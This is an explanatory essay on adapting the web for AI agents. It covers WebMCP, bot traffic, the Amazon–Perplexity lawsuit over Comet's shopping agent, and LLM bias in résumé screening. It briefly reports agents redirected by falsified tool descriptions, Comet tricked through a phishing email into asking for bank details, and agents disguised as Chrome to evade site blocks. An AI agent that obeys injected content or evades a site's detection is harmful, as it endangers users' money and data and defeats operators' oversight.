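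An agent may ignore a button covered by a transparent layer, even though a person can see it. In *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web*, Lù, Kamath and colleagues (2025) point out that a screenshot doesn't show the options inside a closed menu. The HTML usually includes those options, along with a lot that the agent doesn't need. They estimate that a page's code can exceed a million tokens, so a 20-step task could cost about $40 at $2 per million tokens. That is an extreme case, and reading a page the size of Cloudflare's blog post on Markdown 20 times would cost about 65 cents.

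### llms.txt, MCP and WebMCP

The simplest alternative is llms.txt, a text file that gives language models a site's content, or a guide to it, without the layout. *The Web Is Being Made Accessible for AI, Not People* (Zong and Elavsky, 2026) gives the example of Svelte, a tool for building websites, which offers its documentation to AI systems as plain text. Such files help an agent read a site, but they don't help it book or buy anything there.

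To take actions, agents can use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic for connecting to outside tools and data through a common interface. A company runs an MCP server that lists tools agents can call without opening a web page.

WebMCP puts the tools in the web page. *Designing Websites for AI Agents with WebMCP* (Jones, 2026) explains how this works. The developer gives each tool a name, a plain-language description, a list of accepted inputs and a function to run. While the page is open, the browser shows these tools to the agent. The agent picks one and fills in the inputs, and the browser passes them to the function, which runs as part of the site's own code. Developers can write tools in JavaScript, which the proposal calls the imperative version, or add a few labels to an existing HTML form, which it calls the declarative version. With a labelled form, the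 browser fills in the fields and by default leaves the person to submit it.

Staff at Google and Microsoft lead the work. Since version 149 of Chrome, sites have been able to join a trial and use the unfinished feature with real visitors (Chrome for Developers, 2026). The draft specification, the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP*, is not a standard of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops many of the web's shared rules. But Chrome accounted for two-thirds of the requests Cloudflare handled in 2025, so many developers will write for whatever the browser supports, and Google may not need to wait for a standard.

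### A flight search by clicking and by calling a tool

Suppose that in December someone asks an agent for two return tickets from London to New York, leaving on 12 March and coming back on 19 March. On a typical booking page, the agent clicks the "From" box, types "London" and picks an entry from the list that appears. It does the same for New York. It opens a calendar, clicks forward three months and chooses the two dates. Then it opens the passenger menu, adds a second passenger and clicks "Search". That makes 15 actions, and the agent may need to look at the page again after each one. If it gets each action right 98% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it completes the search correctly 74% of the time.

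Google's demonstration flight site has a WebMCP tool called searchFlights, whose inputs appear in Ora's *react-flightsearch*. For the same trip, the agent makes one call with six values: LON, NYC, round-trip, 2027-03-12, 2027-03-19 and 2.

The fixed format prevents some errors. For example, the origin has to be three capital letters, so the agent can't send "London". But the agent still has to choose between LON, which covers all the city's airports, and LHR, which means Heathrow alone. If the user lives next to Gatwick, LHR is probably the wrong choice, even though the format allows it.

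The demonstration tool also has faults. It requires a return date even for a one-way trip, so an agent booking one would have to make up a date, and its format allows 2.5 passengers. These faults matter little in a demonstration, and the site's code may catch them. But people would quickly complain if a visible form required a return date for a one-way ticket, while in a tool that only agents see, the same fault could last for months, like the broken Markdown pages that nobody reports.

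A tool's description can also be false. Jones describes a June 2026 preprint reporting a test in which agents were redirected by tampering with how a page registered and described its tools. hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics* quotes a concession in WebMCP's own specification that there is "no guarantee" a tool does what it declares. A site therefore has to check each call as carefully as it would a form submission, and the browser should ask the user before any sensitive action.

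### The case for a separate interface

Lù and colleagues think researchers have been working on the wrong problem. These researchers train agents to use web pages designed for people or APIs (application programming interfaces, sets of fixed commands that let one program use another) designed for developers. An API usually offers far fewer actions than the web page. An agent trained on a page's code can fail when the developer rewrites that code, even if the page looks the same to visitors.

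"Build the web for agents, not agents for the web" proposes an "agentic web interface", designed for agents from the start. It would follow a common standard, be cheap for sites to run and give the agent only the information it needs. A person could pause the agent and change its instructions at any point. A site could let an agent do more than its API allows but less than a human visitor can. For instance, a shop might let the agent fill a basket but not pay.

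*Building the Web for Agents* (Schultze, Schoenfeld and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype called VOIX, which adds two kinds of HTML element, one for actions and one for facts about the current state of the page. A browser extension collects these and sends them, with the user's request, to the language model the user has chosen. The website has no access to the conversation, and the only page information the model receives is what the site has declared. This protects privacy better than sending the model a screenshot of the whole screen.

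Sixteen people with varying experience of web development then spent three days building six applications with VOIX. They rated it 72 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, slightly above the average of 68. The researchers also timed VOIX against Comet, an AI browser made by Perplexity, and BrowserGym, a research system for agents that work through the ordinary page. The table gives the times for five of the 11 tasks, in seconds.

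| Task | VOIX | Comet | BrowserGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate a triangle | 1.1 | 89.1 | Failed |
| Delete the selected object | 1.0 | 16.3 | 5.7 |
| Create a week's workout plan | 14.4 | 229.5 | 1,271.0 |
| Start day 1 of the plan | 1.1 | Failed | 26.3 |
| Report on tasks in progress | 1.3 | 4.4 | 6.9 |

VOIX finished all 11 tasks. On the ten that Comet also finished, Comet typically took about 14 times as long. The test favored VOIX, because the developers had already written suitable tools for these applications. If a user wants something for which nobody wrote a tool, VOIX can't help, while a clicking agent can at least try.

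Writing good tools was harder than learning the system. Some teams weren't sure which actions were worth offering. Tools that copy single clicks save little time, while a larger one such as "create a workout plan" is fast only if its developer foresaw the kind of plan the user wants. Schultze and colleagues also warn that tools can stop matching the visible page as developers change it.

### What blind users had already asked for

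Zong and Elavsky object that blind people who use screen readers have spent decades asking for clear, structured text versions of complicated pages, mostly without success, while developers are giving AI companies something similar within a couple of years. Zong and Elavsky cite a 2026 study of the top million web pages that found accessibility flaws on more than 95% of sites.

The new formats don't necessarily help blind people. A single block of plain text can suit a language model, but people using screen readers need headings and descriptive links to navigate it. As models get better at interpreting images, site owners who care mainly about agents also have less reason to write descriptions of them.

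Zong and Elavsky compare this with dropped kerbs, which wheelchair users fought for and which now also help people with prams and suitcases. In the early 1970s, disabled activists in Berkeley, California, poured their own cement ramps at night while police threatened to arrest them. Developers, by contrast, build agent-friendly pages for a well-funded industry, and disabled people benefit only by accident, if at all. In Zong and Elavsky's example of road markings, carmakers wanted clearer lane lines for automated vehicles, and the lines help everyone who drives at night, though it is still fair to complain that officials acted only when an industry asked.

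Kulikowski and More are more optimistic. Like Google's John Mueller, they think good design serves both people and agents. They say everything they recommend for agents "also makes sites better for humans". That is clearly right for most of their list, including properly labelled HTML buttons, but the list also includes WebMCP tools, which people can't see or press.

Apple's Safari team objects to that exception, and in June 2026 it formally opposed WebMCP. *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* (Grigsby, 2026) quotes the team's argument that if an agent can't use a page, the page's HTML needs fixing, and that fixing it would help people too. The team regards an agent as a kind of assistive technology, which should use a site the way its user would.

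W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026) records a public review by the W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG). In it, Google's Dominic Farolino, an editor of the WebMCP draft, replied that Apple's Siri operates Mac apps through a similar layer of declared actions, even though those apps are known for good accessibility. Yoav Weiss, who is adding WebMCP to Shopify's online shops, listed tools for searching a catalogue, showing a product variant and looking up a shop's policies. Standard HTML cannot describe all of these, and Weiss expects that agreeing on a way to do so would take years.

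Another participant reported a company benchmark in which agents that worked through the page used roughly five to ten times as many tokens as agents using WebMCP, and took four to five times as long. The savings are probably real, though their exact size is doubtful. Sites can still keep the tools visible to people, since the labelled-form version gives agents typed inputs through an ordinary form that anyone can use.

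Developers seem to prefer the JavaScript version. Farolino reported about 172 million registrations of JavaScript tools in Chrome's trial, compared with only 20,000 for labelled forms. But according to notes from a meeting that same week, he put the figure for labelled forms at a couple of million, so it needs checking. Both figures also count registrations rather than websites, so one company adding the same tools to thousands of shops could account for much of the total.

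In an interim view on 26 October 2026, the architecture group accepted that agents can be slow, brittle and expensive on ordinary pages, and that WebMCP addresses this. But it worried about a "web for agents", in which some sites would no longer work for people using a mouse, keyboard or screen reader. Members disagreed about how serious the problem is, and the group has not reached a final position.

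WebMCP's tools work only while a page is open in a browser, so for now people can still use the site themselves. A more immediate risk is that the page will do less than the tools. In the minutes of W3C's *APA Weekly Teleconference* (2026), a meeting of its accessibility specialists, one member asks whether people would know about features they could reach only by switching on an agent. People who keep agents off for privacy or security reasons would be left with a worse version of the site.

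Agents could also help disabled people directly. Someone who can't use a calendar widget could tell an agent the dates instead. One member of the architecture group noted that people with mild impairments often don't realise a site's existing features could help them, and an agent might find those features for them.

It is not yet clear whether preparing sites for agents has made them more accessible. Kulikowski and More offer no measurements. The 95% figure is discouraging, but a single year can't show a trend, and a count of sites with any flaw would miss the improvement at a site that fixed nine of its ten flaws. A better test would compare the same sites before and after they added llms.txt or WebMCP.

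### How much traffic comes from bots

Site owners often hear that they must adapt because machines now outnumber people online. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced the shift in June 2026. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that bots made 57.5% of requests for web pages. According to IBM's *The web's top user?*, this had never happened before.

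Cloudflare's earlier data contradict that. According to Belson's *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review*, non-AI bots made half of all requests for HTML pages at the start of 2025, seven percentage points more than people. People therefore made about 43%, almost exactly their share in June 2026. In early June 2025, non-AI bots led by as much as 25 points. By December, people had recovered to 47%, still less than all bots combined. Unless Cloudflare has changed how it counts, bots passed people well before Prince's announcement.

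Other counts differ. Thales, a French technology and security group, puts bots at 53% of traffic and dates the crossover to 2023. TechSpot's *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* mentions a 2024 estimate of 42% from Akamai, another company that carries web traffic. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) gives 35.5% for the third quarter of 2026, using Cloudflare's data.

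The two Cloudflare figures differ mainly because one covers only requests for pages and the other covers all requests. When a person opens a page, the browser also loads images, fonts and scripts, which many bots skip. If a person's visit generates about two and a half times as many requests per page as a bot's, bots would make 57.5% of page requests but only 35.5% of all requests.

Most of these bots aren't agents acting for a user. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) counted all of the 57.4% it reported as AI agents, but the category also includes search engines' crawlers, price scrapers and programs that check whether a site is working. In 2025, AI bots averaged 4.2% of page requests, slightly less than Google's main crawler alone. Most AI crawling collected text to train models. At its peak, crawling for training generated 32 times as much traffic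 as visits prompted by users' questions to chatbots.

Visits on behalf of users are growing fast, though. Cloudflare saw them rise more than fifteenfold in 2025. The security company HUMAN found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms rose about eightyfold (7,851%) in a year, from what must have been a small base.

Request counts can overstate or understate agents' share of web use. IBM's Sandi Besen points out that one question to a research agent may trigger 20 searches. If people and agents ran the same number of errands, but people opened five pages per errand and agents opened 20, agents would make 80% of the requests. But an agent working inside someone's browser can look just like a person, so some traffic counted as human probably comes from agents.

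The companies that publish these figures have a commercial interest in bot traffic. Cloudflare offers tools to block bots, charge them and serve them Markdown, while Thales and HUMAN sell protection against them. Prince called the data "a bit messy". The growth is real enough, but a site owner deciding whether to write tools for agents should check the site's own logs to see how many visitors are agents and what they came for.

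### The cost of proving you're human

Site owners have good reasons to block some bots. Repeated automated visits can slow a site down for everyone else, and many owners don't want AI companies training on their work. One common defence is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Lù and colleagues note that these puzzles have become more complex as agents have become more capable, which makes them harder for people too. Visual puzzles are a particular problem for people who can't see them.

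Other systems check a visitor's behavior for signs of automation, without asking the visitor anything. Osmonbekov reports that researchers at the University of Bamberg found "soft block" rates of 7% to 15% from detection systems misfiring on real traffic. A soft block typically means an extra check or a limited page instead of an outright refusal. At a 10% rate, someone who visited 20 such sites in a day would be soft-blocked at two of them on average. The blocks may not be evenly spread. Someone who navigates by keyboard, or hides their location for privacy, could look suspicious on every site that uses the same system.

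Stricter detection will probably mistake more people for bots, because any test that catches an agent designed to browse like a person is one that some people also fail.

It would be fairer to make agents identify themselves. Cloudflare already recognises "signed agents", which are user-controlled and carry a cryptographic signature that a site can check. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every agent declare what it is, whom it represents and what it intends to do. In return it would get the same access as its user, subject to limits on speed. Most of this is sensible, and the speed limit would address the worry about overloaded sites. But requiring agents to declare whom they represent goes too far. People can read most websites without giving their name, and they should still be able to when they send software to read for them.

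Identification also makes discrimination easier, since a site can refuse any agent it recognises. If a blind person relies on an agent to use the web, a site that blocks the agent also blocks that person. Lù and colleagues raise a similar problem with robots.txt, the file in which sites list the bots they don't want. If regulators made it binding, a ban aimed at crawlers could also shut out agents that assist disabled people.

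### Sites that depend on human visitors

Search engines used to copy websites' pages and send back readers, who saw the sites' advertisements. AI companies send far fewer readers. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic's crawlers requested roughly 25,000 to 100,000 pages for every visitor its services sent to a site, according to Belson. Google's ratio ranged from about 3 to 30 over the year. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, since Google runs a search engine, which is meant to send people to other sites, but sites that depend on advertising still need those readers.

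Google also sends websites fewer readers when an AI system answers the question directly. Bandara and colleagues cite a finding that the top search result's click rate fell from 27% to 11%, so the same number of searches brings 59% fewer visits. They also cite publishers who report losing 70% to 80% of their visitors from search. Those publishers are probably among the worst hit, but even a 59% loss would be enough to close many sites that rely on advertising.

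Prince told NBC News that "bots don't click on ads", The Washington Times (2026) reported. He suggested charging them for access. That would also suit his company, Cloudflare, which had already begun to block AI crawlers by default in July 2025 and introduced a system that lets sites charge for each page crawled. Bandara and colleagues think an agent should owe a site whatever its user would have owed. That works for a subscription, which the agent could use on its user's behalf, but not for a free news site, which depends on human attention that an agent can't provide.

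IBM's Rynne Whitnah expects more publishers to put their best work behind paywalls. People who have never used an agent would then lose free access to articles they used to read, and better page design wouldn't restore it.

Shops are in a different position because they earn money from sales. An agent that buys a pair of shoes is worth as much to them as a person who does, or nearly as much if the shop also hoped to sell the person something else. In 2025, 77% of agent traffic went to product search pages, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026). This helps explain why Shopify is writing tools for agents while many publishers try to keep AI crawlers out. But some shops also want to keep agents out, and Amazon has gone to court to stop Perplexity's agents from shopping on its site.

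## Who may send an AI agent into an online shop

Amazon has been trying to keep Perplexity's shopping agents out of its store since 2024. Most operators in the earlier cases changed something to accommodate machines, but Amazon is turning them away even though they make purchases for its customers.

*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter written on Amazon's behalf, describes how the company's dispute with Perplexity, an AI startup, began. Perplexity's Buy with Pro feature placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity ran itself. This could make returns awkward because the items weren't bought through the customers' own accounts. In November 2024 Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep AI agents out of the store until the two companies reached terms. They never reached terms, and in 2025 Perplexity released a product that shops in the customer's own account.

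### How Comet shops

Comet is Perplexity's AI browser, which runs on the user's own computer and has an optional agent called the Assistant. When someone already logged in to Amazon asks the Assistant to buy paper towels, the browser loads a page from Amazon as usual. The Assistant then sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to click or type until the order is complete.

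Perplexity's servers direct every step, but only the customer's browser exchanges messages with Amazon. The law firm Wilson Sonsini stresses this detail because the outcome of the appeal later depended on it.

Every browser also sends websites a line of text, called a user-agent string, that names the program making the request. According to Amazon, Comet's string identified it as Google Chrome. Amazon wanted the string to show when the Assistant was active. Perplexity had an obvious reason to refuse, because Amazon openly acknowledged that it could then block the Assistant.

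On 19 August 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier to block Comet. Within 24 hours, Perplexity had released a version that got past it, according to PPC Land's report on the complaint. Talks with Perplexity's chief executive in September did not resolve the dispute.

Kaba's letter of 31 October gives Amazon's other reasons. Kaba argues that Comet may not choose the best price or delivery method and doesn't let customers add an item to a delivery already on its way, which can save time and packaging. The letter also cites security researchers who got Comet to open an obvious phishing email, visit the malicious site and ask the user for bank details. An agent that can spend money and can be tricked by what it reads is a real risk, so a shop has good reason to want to know when one is in a customer's account.

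Perplexity replied publicly that Amazon was threatening "all internet users". According to Digital Commerce 360 (2025), it said that Comet stores login details only on the user's device. This answers part of the security complaint, but the screenshots go to Perplexity, and a screenshot of an account page could include an address or past orders.

### The injunction of March 2026

Amazon sued on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. To get one, a company has to show that it will probably win, that it will otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair, and that fairness and the public interest favour the order.

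Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon's request for an order against Perplexity on 9 March 2026. The federal law at issue applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, obtains information from it and causes at least $5,000 of loss in a year. Amazon easily passed that threshold because of what it paid staff to build tools to detect and block Comet. Chesney held that a customer's permission to enter the account was not enough, because Amazon had refused permission. The order banned Comet's Assistant from the store and told Perplexity to destroy the data Comet had collected there.

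Amazon had a useful precedent. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found the company Power Ventures liable for continuing to use Facebook after Facebook had blocked it and told it to stop. The court said that technical tricks did not excuse continued access once a site had withdrawn permission, and releasing an update within a day to get past a barrier looks very much like such a trick.

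The injunction never took effect. The Ninth Circuit paused it a week later (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026) and heard the appeal in June.

### Why the appeals court said the customer enters the site

On 4 August 2026, three judges overturned the injunction. They barely needed to consider authorization, because they decided that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers.

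They reasoned that the law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, so the Assistant itself can't break it. They took access to mean entering a computer system, and concluded that the customer enters Amazon's with the Assistant's help, while Perplexity's servers never do. The California claim failed for the same reason, although that law defines access more broadly.

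The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in favour of the accused. The anti-hacking law carries criminal as well as civil penalties. If Perplexity were hacking Amazon, a customer who asked the Assistant to buy something might be helping to commit a crime, and the judges doubted that Congress had meant that. This seems to me the most persuasive part of the decision as it applies to ordinary shoppers, because it doesn't depend on where the servers are.

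The Ninth Circuit judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm unpersuasive. They considered the worry about poor choices of price or product weak and abstract, and the security concerns unconvincing, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*. Customers who got a bad deal would blame the Assistant they had chosen. PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* reports that Perplexity had also argued that Amazon could not point to a lost sale or a dissatisfied customer in eight months. The judges wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent ...".

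Amazon asked for a rehearing before 11 judges and made a better argument than the ones about price. A customer may say only "order paper towels", and Perplexity's system then picks Amazon, uses the stored login and clicks through to the checkout. Amazon concluded that such a customer "never chose to visit the Amazon store", as quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*.

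That is a fair description of who picks the shop, but a less convincing one of hacking, since the customer logged in to Amazon at some point and left the Assistant able to use the account. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court turned Amazon down again on 10 September and left the August ruling in place.

### What Amazon can still do

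When Amazon lost its injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent, the judges ruled only on two anti-hacking laws and one product, and only on whether Amazon would probably win. They expressly left tort claims open. Wilson Sonsini lists trespass, interference with business relationships and the federal law against bypassing digital locks among the claims Amazon might still try. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, therefore goes too far in concluding that retailers now face agents that "no statute lets them bar".

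Contract may be the most useful of these. In a footnote, the judges wrote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. The law firm Ropes & Gray cites the case of hiQ, which collected public data from LinkedIn. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the anti-hacking law in 2022. Later that year a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

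Using an agent could create a legal problem for shoppers, because they agreed to Amazon's terms. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, raises this in comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. If the customer is the one entering the site, Amazon might have a claim against the customer. Suing customers would be terrible publicity, but closing their accounts would be cheap and easy.

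How an agent works matters too. Cooley expects more legal risk for agents that act with more autonomy, or whose makers' servers contact the shop directly. So an agent running on a laptop may be lawful when the same agent running in a data centre is not, even for the same purchase, and few customers will know which kind they have.

### Amazon blocks Meta's agent

Meta's new agent, Muse, is the second kind. It runs on Meta's own cloud computers and keeps users' login details in secure storage there, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Amazon asked Meta to leave its store out of Muse, and Meta declined. On the evening of 20 September 2026, Amazon started telling Muse, in a pop-up message, that an unauthorized AI agent was violating the store's conditions of use.

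Amazon made the familiar complaints that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to capture login details and ignores the personalised parts of the store. Meta had already said that Muse can use a password without seeing it.

The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, and that Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law. The accusation could matter a great deal because the August ruling depends heavily on a description of how the system works.

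The ruling took away one of Amazon's legal means of stopping agents, but no court has ordered Amazon to let them in. It can still block any agent it detects, and TechSpot reports that it is working to block Google's and OpenAI's as well. This gives makers of agents an incentive to make them hard to detect, which is bad for everyone, including customers who would like their shop to notice when a stranger's program is using their account.

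### Advertising and the customer relationship

Amazon earned about $68 billion from advertising last year, around a tenth of its revenue. Much of that depends on people looking at sponsored products while they search for something else. SiliconANGLE (2025) suggests that Amazon may object to AI agents mainly because of this income, not the quality of the shopping, since targeted advertising doesn't work unless people see the page. Perplexity made a similar argument to the appeals court, accusing Amazon of wanting to "bombard" people with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

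The Assistant could still pick a sponsored product, because the screenshots it works from include them. Advertisers may also be charged for an agent's clicks. If they pay 50 cents a click and an agent opens five sponsored listings to compare them, together they owe $2.50 for a customer who never saw their products. According to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, Amazon says it has to identify automated traffic before it bills advertisers. This is harder when an agent passes for Chrome.

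Amazon would also lose some chances to sell customers something extra. It says these offers help people discover products, and sometimes they do, but a person who wants only paper towels may be glad to skip them.

Amazon doesn't object to shopping agents in general. Its Buy For Me tool lets people buy from other brands without leaving Amazon's app. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026), Amazon put its own assistant, Alexa for Shopping, into the search bar by default in May 2026, replacing one that people had to click on. Scot Wingo, who advises retailers on AI agents, told Modern Retail (2025) that Amazon wants to be "the front door" of the internet, not its back end.

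Amazon compares outside agents to food delivery apps, which need a restaurant's consent before they take orders for it. Perplexity compares the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at the checkout. Neither comparison is quite right. A delivery app has its own menus, prices and accounts, while the Assistant uses the customer's existing account. Safari, unlike the Assistant, doesn't decide where to shop.

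### One purchase with a signed record

Much of the argument is about things a shop can't see, such as whether the customer asked for the order. Payment protocols for agents try to record this. Google announced one, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. Buying the paper towels with it would go roughly as follows.

1. The customer asks for paper towels for no more than $20, delivered by Friday. If the agent is to buy them unsupervised, the customer signs this instruction with a cryptographic key, which makes later changes detectable.
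2. The agent finds a shop that accepts the protocol. The shop puts together a basket and signs it, which commits the shop to the product and the price.
3. A customer who is present checks the basket and signs that too. Otherwise the agent relies on the instruction from the first step.
4. A separate payment provider supplies the card details, so the agent never needs to handle the card number. The bank receives a notice that an agent took part, and can refuse the payment or ask the customer to confirm it.

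The signatures help when something goes wrong. If the agent spends $45, the record shows that it broke a limit. If the shop sends napkins, the signed basket shows that the order was for paper towels. But if the agent buys terrible paper towels for $19, the record shows no violation and doesn't help the customer. The record also doesn't determine who pays for a mistake, which depends on the contracts between the parties and on consumer law.

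A protocol of this kind would address Amazon's complaint about disguised agents, but it wouldn't have settled the dispute. Proof that a customer consented doesn't oblige a shop to sell. Someone also has to decide which agents' signatures to trust, and in Amazon's store that is Amazon, which competes with those agents. If banks or card networks kept the list instead, they would have less reason to favour Amazon's assistant, but a small developer left off it could lose access to thousands of shops at once.

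An agent that identifies itself is easier to refuse, so a fairer rule would let a large shop refuse one only for a stated reason, such as a security flaw or excessive traffic, and let the agent's maker challenge that reason before an independent reviewer. Amazon's evidence about phishing might well justify a refusal under this rule, but protecting its advertising revenue shouldn't.

### A helper that chooses the shop

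Bishop (2026), in *Amazon's fight with Meta*, asks whether shoppers want agents. Those who do presumably hope for lower prices and less effort. An agent can compare ten shops for the shopper, and it doesn't have to follow the order in which Amazon lists its products. That would strengthen the shopper's position against Amazon.

The paper towels argument is the best reason to doubt this. If Perplexity picks the shop when the customer doesn't name one, it has some of the power that Amazon now has and could sell it in the same way. Sellers already pay Amazon to be noticed, and they presumably recover some of the cost through their prices. If they paid agents' makers instead, the towels would cost the same.

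The lawsuit can't show which of these is happening. Amazon argued that Comet might not choose the best price, and Perplexity answered that no unhappy customer had turned up, but many customers who overpay by a dollar never find out. A better test would be to give people with and without agents the same shopping list, then compare what they paid, how long they took and how much they returned.

An agent that always makes the same choice poses a greater risk to sellers. Suppose ten sellers offer similar paper towels, and human shoppers spread their purchases evenly, so each has 10% of sales. If 40% of shoppers switch to an agent that always picks the same seller, that seller's share rises to 46% and the other nine drop to 6% each. A real agent's choices would probably vary more, but a small seller could still lose a large part of its business because of a preference that nobody chose and nobody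 has explained to it.

People who shop without an agent have lost little so far. They can still open Amazon's site and buy what they like, though Amazon's assistant now appears when they search. They would be worse off if shops began to offer discounts only through agents, or showed more advertising to people who still browse the site themselves.

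## Job applications read by machines

Job applicants can't choose who or what reads their applications, and at large companies software usually reads them first. Harvard Gazette's *Answer to U.S. labor shortage? 'Hidden' workforce* (2021) reported that about 99% of Fortune 500 companies used automated systems to screen applicants.

### From upload to a recruiter's screen

Screening software first parses the résumé into fields such as employer, job title, dates and qualifications. This makes the applicant legible in Scott's sense, and information that doesn't fit a field is likely to be lost.

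Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, told WorkingNation that employers can then set variables to keep applicants in the pool, exclude them or rank them. A typical filter rejects anyone without a degree. Fuller said almost half of US employers also exclude people with a résumé gap of more than six months.

The software may then rank the remaining applicants. More than 11,500 organizations use Workday's products, which include a feature called Candidate Skills Match that compares a résumé with the job posting. The ranked list is often the first thing a recruiter sees, and a busy recruiter may read only the top of it.

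Suppose Dana sold software for six years at a small company that called her job "customer happiness lead". She then took eight months off to care for her father, and now she is applying to be a sales manager. The parser records her dates correctly, but the software has no field for the reason she took time off, and the gap filter rejects her. If the employer turns that filter off, the next one rejects her because none of her previous job titles includes "sales". If she gets past that too, she ranks 180th out of 400 because she wrote about keeping clients happy and the posting mentions quotas, and the recruiter reads only the first 30 résumés. A person who read hers would probably have understood her experience and the gap within a minute.

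Veterans have the same difficulty in real life, according to Fuller, because the military describes skills in different words from those employers search for.

Several filters that each seem mild can together reject most suitable applicants. If each of five filters wrongly removes 15% of the suitable applicants who reach it, and their errors are independent, only 44% pass all five (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44).

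### What employers admitted in 2021

Fuller co-wrote "Hidden Workers" (2021), a study by Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture of people who want work but whom employers overlook. The researchers surveyed more than 8,000 such people and more than 2,250 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany, according to American City & County's *Recruiting ‘hidden workers’ can help public administrators fill vacancies, improve productivity*. They estimated that the United States alone had 27 million hidden workers, including carers, veterans, immigrants, disabled people and people with criminal records.

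ITPro's *Automated hiring systems are rejecting qualified candidates* reports that 88% of employers agreed their hiring process screened out qualified, highly skilled people who didn't match the exact criteria in the job description. For middle-skill jobs, 94% agreed.

These percentages measure how many employers think this happens, not how often it does. An employer that loses one good applicant a year could give the same answer as one that loses hundreds. The 27 million also include people whom software did not reject, since the largest group in the estimate is those not in work, education or training, and many of them face other obstacles.

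The study is more convincing on why companies keep the filters. Companies turned to software as applicant numbers grew over two decades, according to the World Economic Forum's *Automated hiring systems are ‘hiding’ candidates from recruiters* (2021). Fuller says that most companies reward recruiters for filling jobs quickly and cheaply, and don't check whether new hires stay or get promoted. So when a filter rejects Dana, the recruiter loses nothing, while Dana loses a chance at the job and the sales department complains that it can't find anyone.

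Fuller wanted software with more nuance than a yes-or-no filter. He didn't want employers to go back to reading every application by hand, since the old system was biased too. Language models can provide some of this nuance. A good one should be able to infer that a "customer happiness lead" who sold software worked in sales.

### Language models that prefer machine-written résumés

Language models may introduce a different bias, a preference for their own writing. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people in 24 occupations had written before AI writing tools became common. They removed the summary at the top of each one and had several language models write a replacement from the rest of the résumé. They then showed a model its own summary and the human one for the same person, in random order, and asked it to pick the stronger.

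The researchers measured bias as how often a model chose its own summary minus how often it chose the human one, so zero means no preference. After they adjusted for differences in length, tone, vocabulary and similar features, the five larger models they tested scored between 67% and 82%. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored highest, which means it would pick its own summary about 91% of the time.

The models might have written better summaries, and a statistical adjustment can't fully rule this out. The researchers therefore also asked 18 people to judge a sample of pairs. The three models checked this way tended to choose their own summaries even when people thought the human one was better. Each comparison had only three judges with 30 pairs each, so this check on the main result is useful but imprecise.

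The evidence that models prefer machine-written text to human text is much stronger than the evidence that each prefers its own, so "self-preference" is a slightly misleading name for the finding. When models compared their own summaries with those of other models, the results were weak and mixed. After the same adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own work over GPT-4o's by 12%, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's to its own. For applicants, using any good AI tool probably matters more than guessing which one the employer uses. A shopping agent might also favour machine-written product descriptions.

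Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting. In each run, a model chose four finalists from ten résumés, two for each of five people. One résumé in each pair had a summary written by a human, and the other had a summary written by the model doing the choosing. Résumés with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The gap was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

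Half of this simulated pool had used the employer's own model, which is unlikely in practice. The paired tests gave the judge only the summaries, without the job posting or work history. Newer models have since replaced all those tested. The direction of the effect is credible, but the percentages are not reliable estimates for a real employer in 2026.

The researchers tried two corrections. In one, they told the model not to consider whether a person or an AI had written the résumé. In the other, they took a majority vote among the original model and two much smaller ones that showed little bias. The table gives the bias score in each case.

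| Model | No correction | Instruction | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

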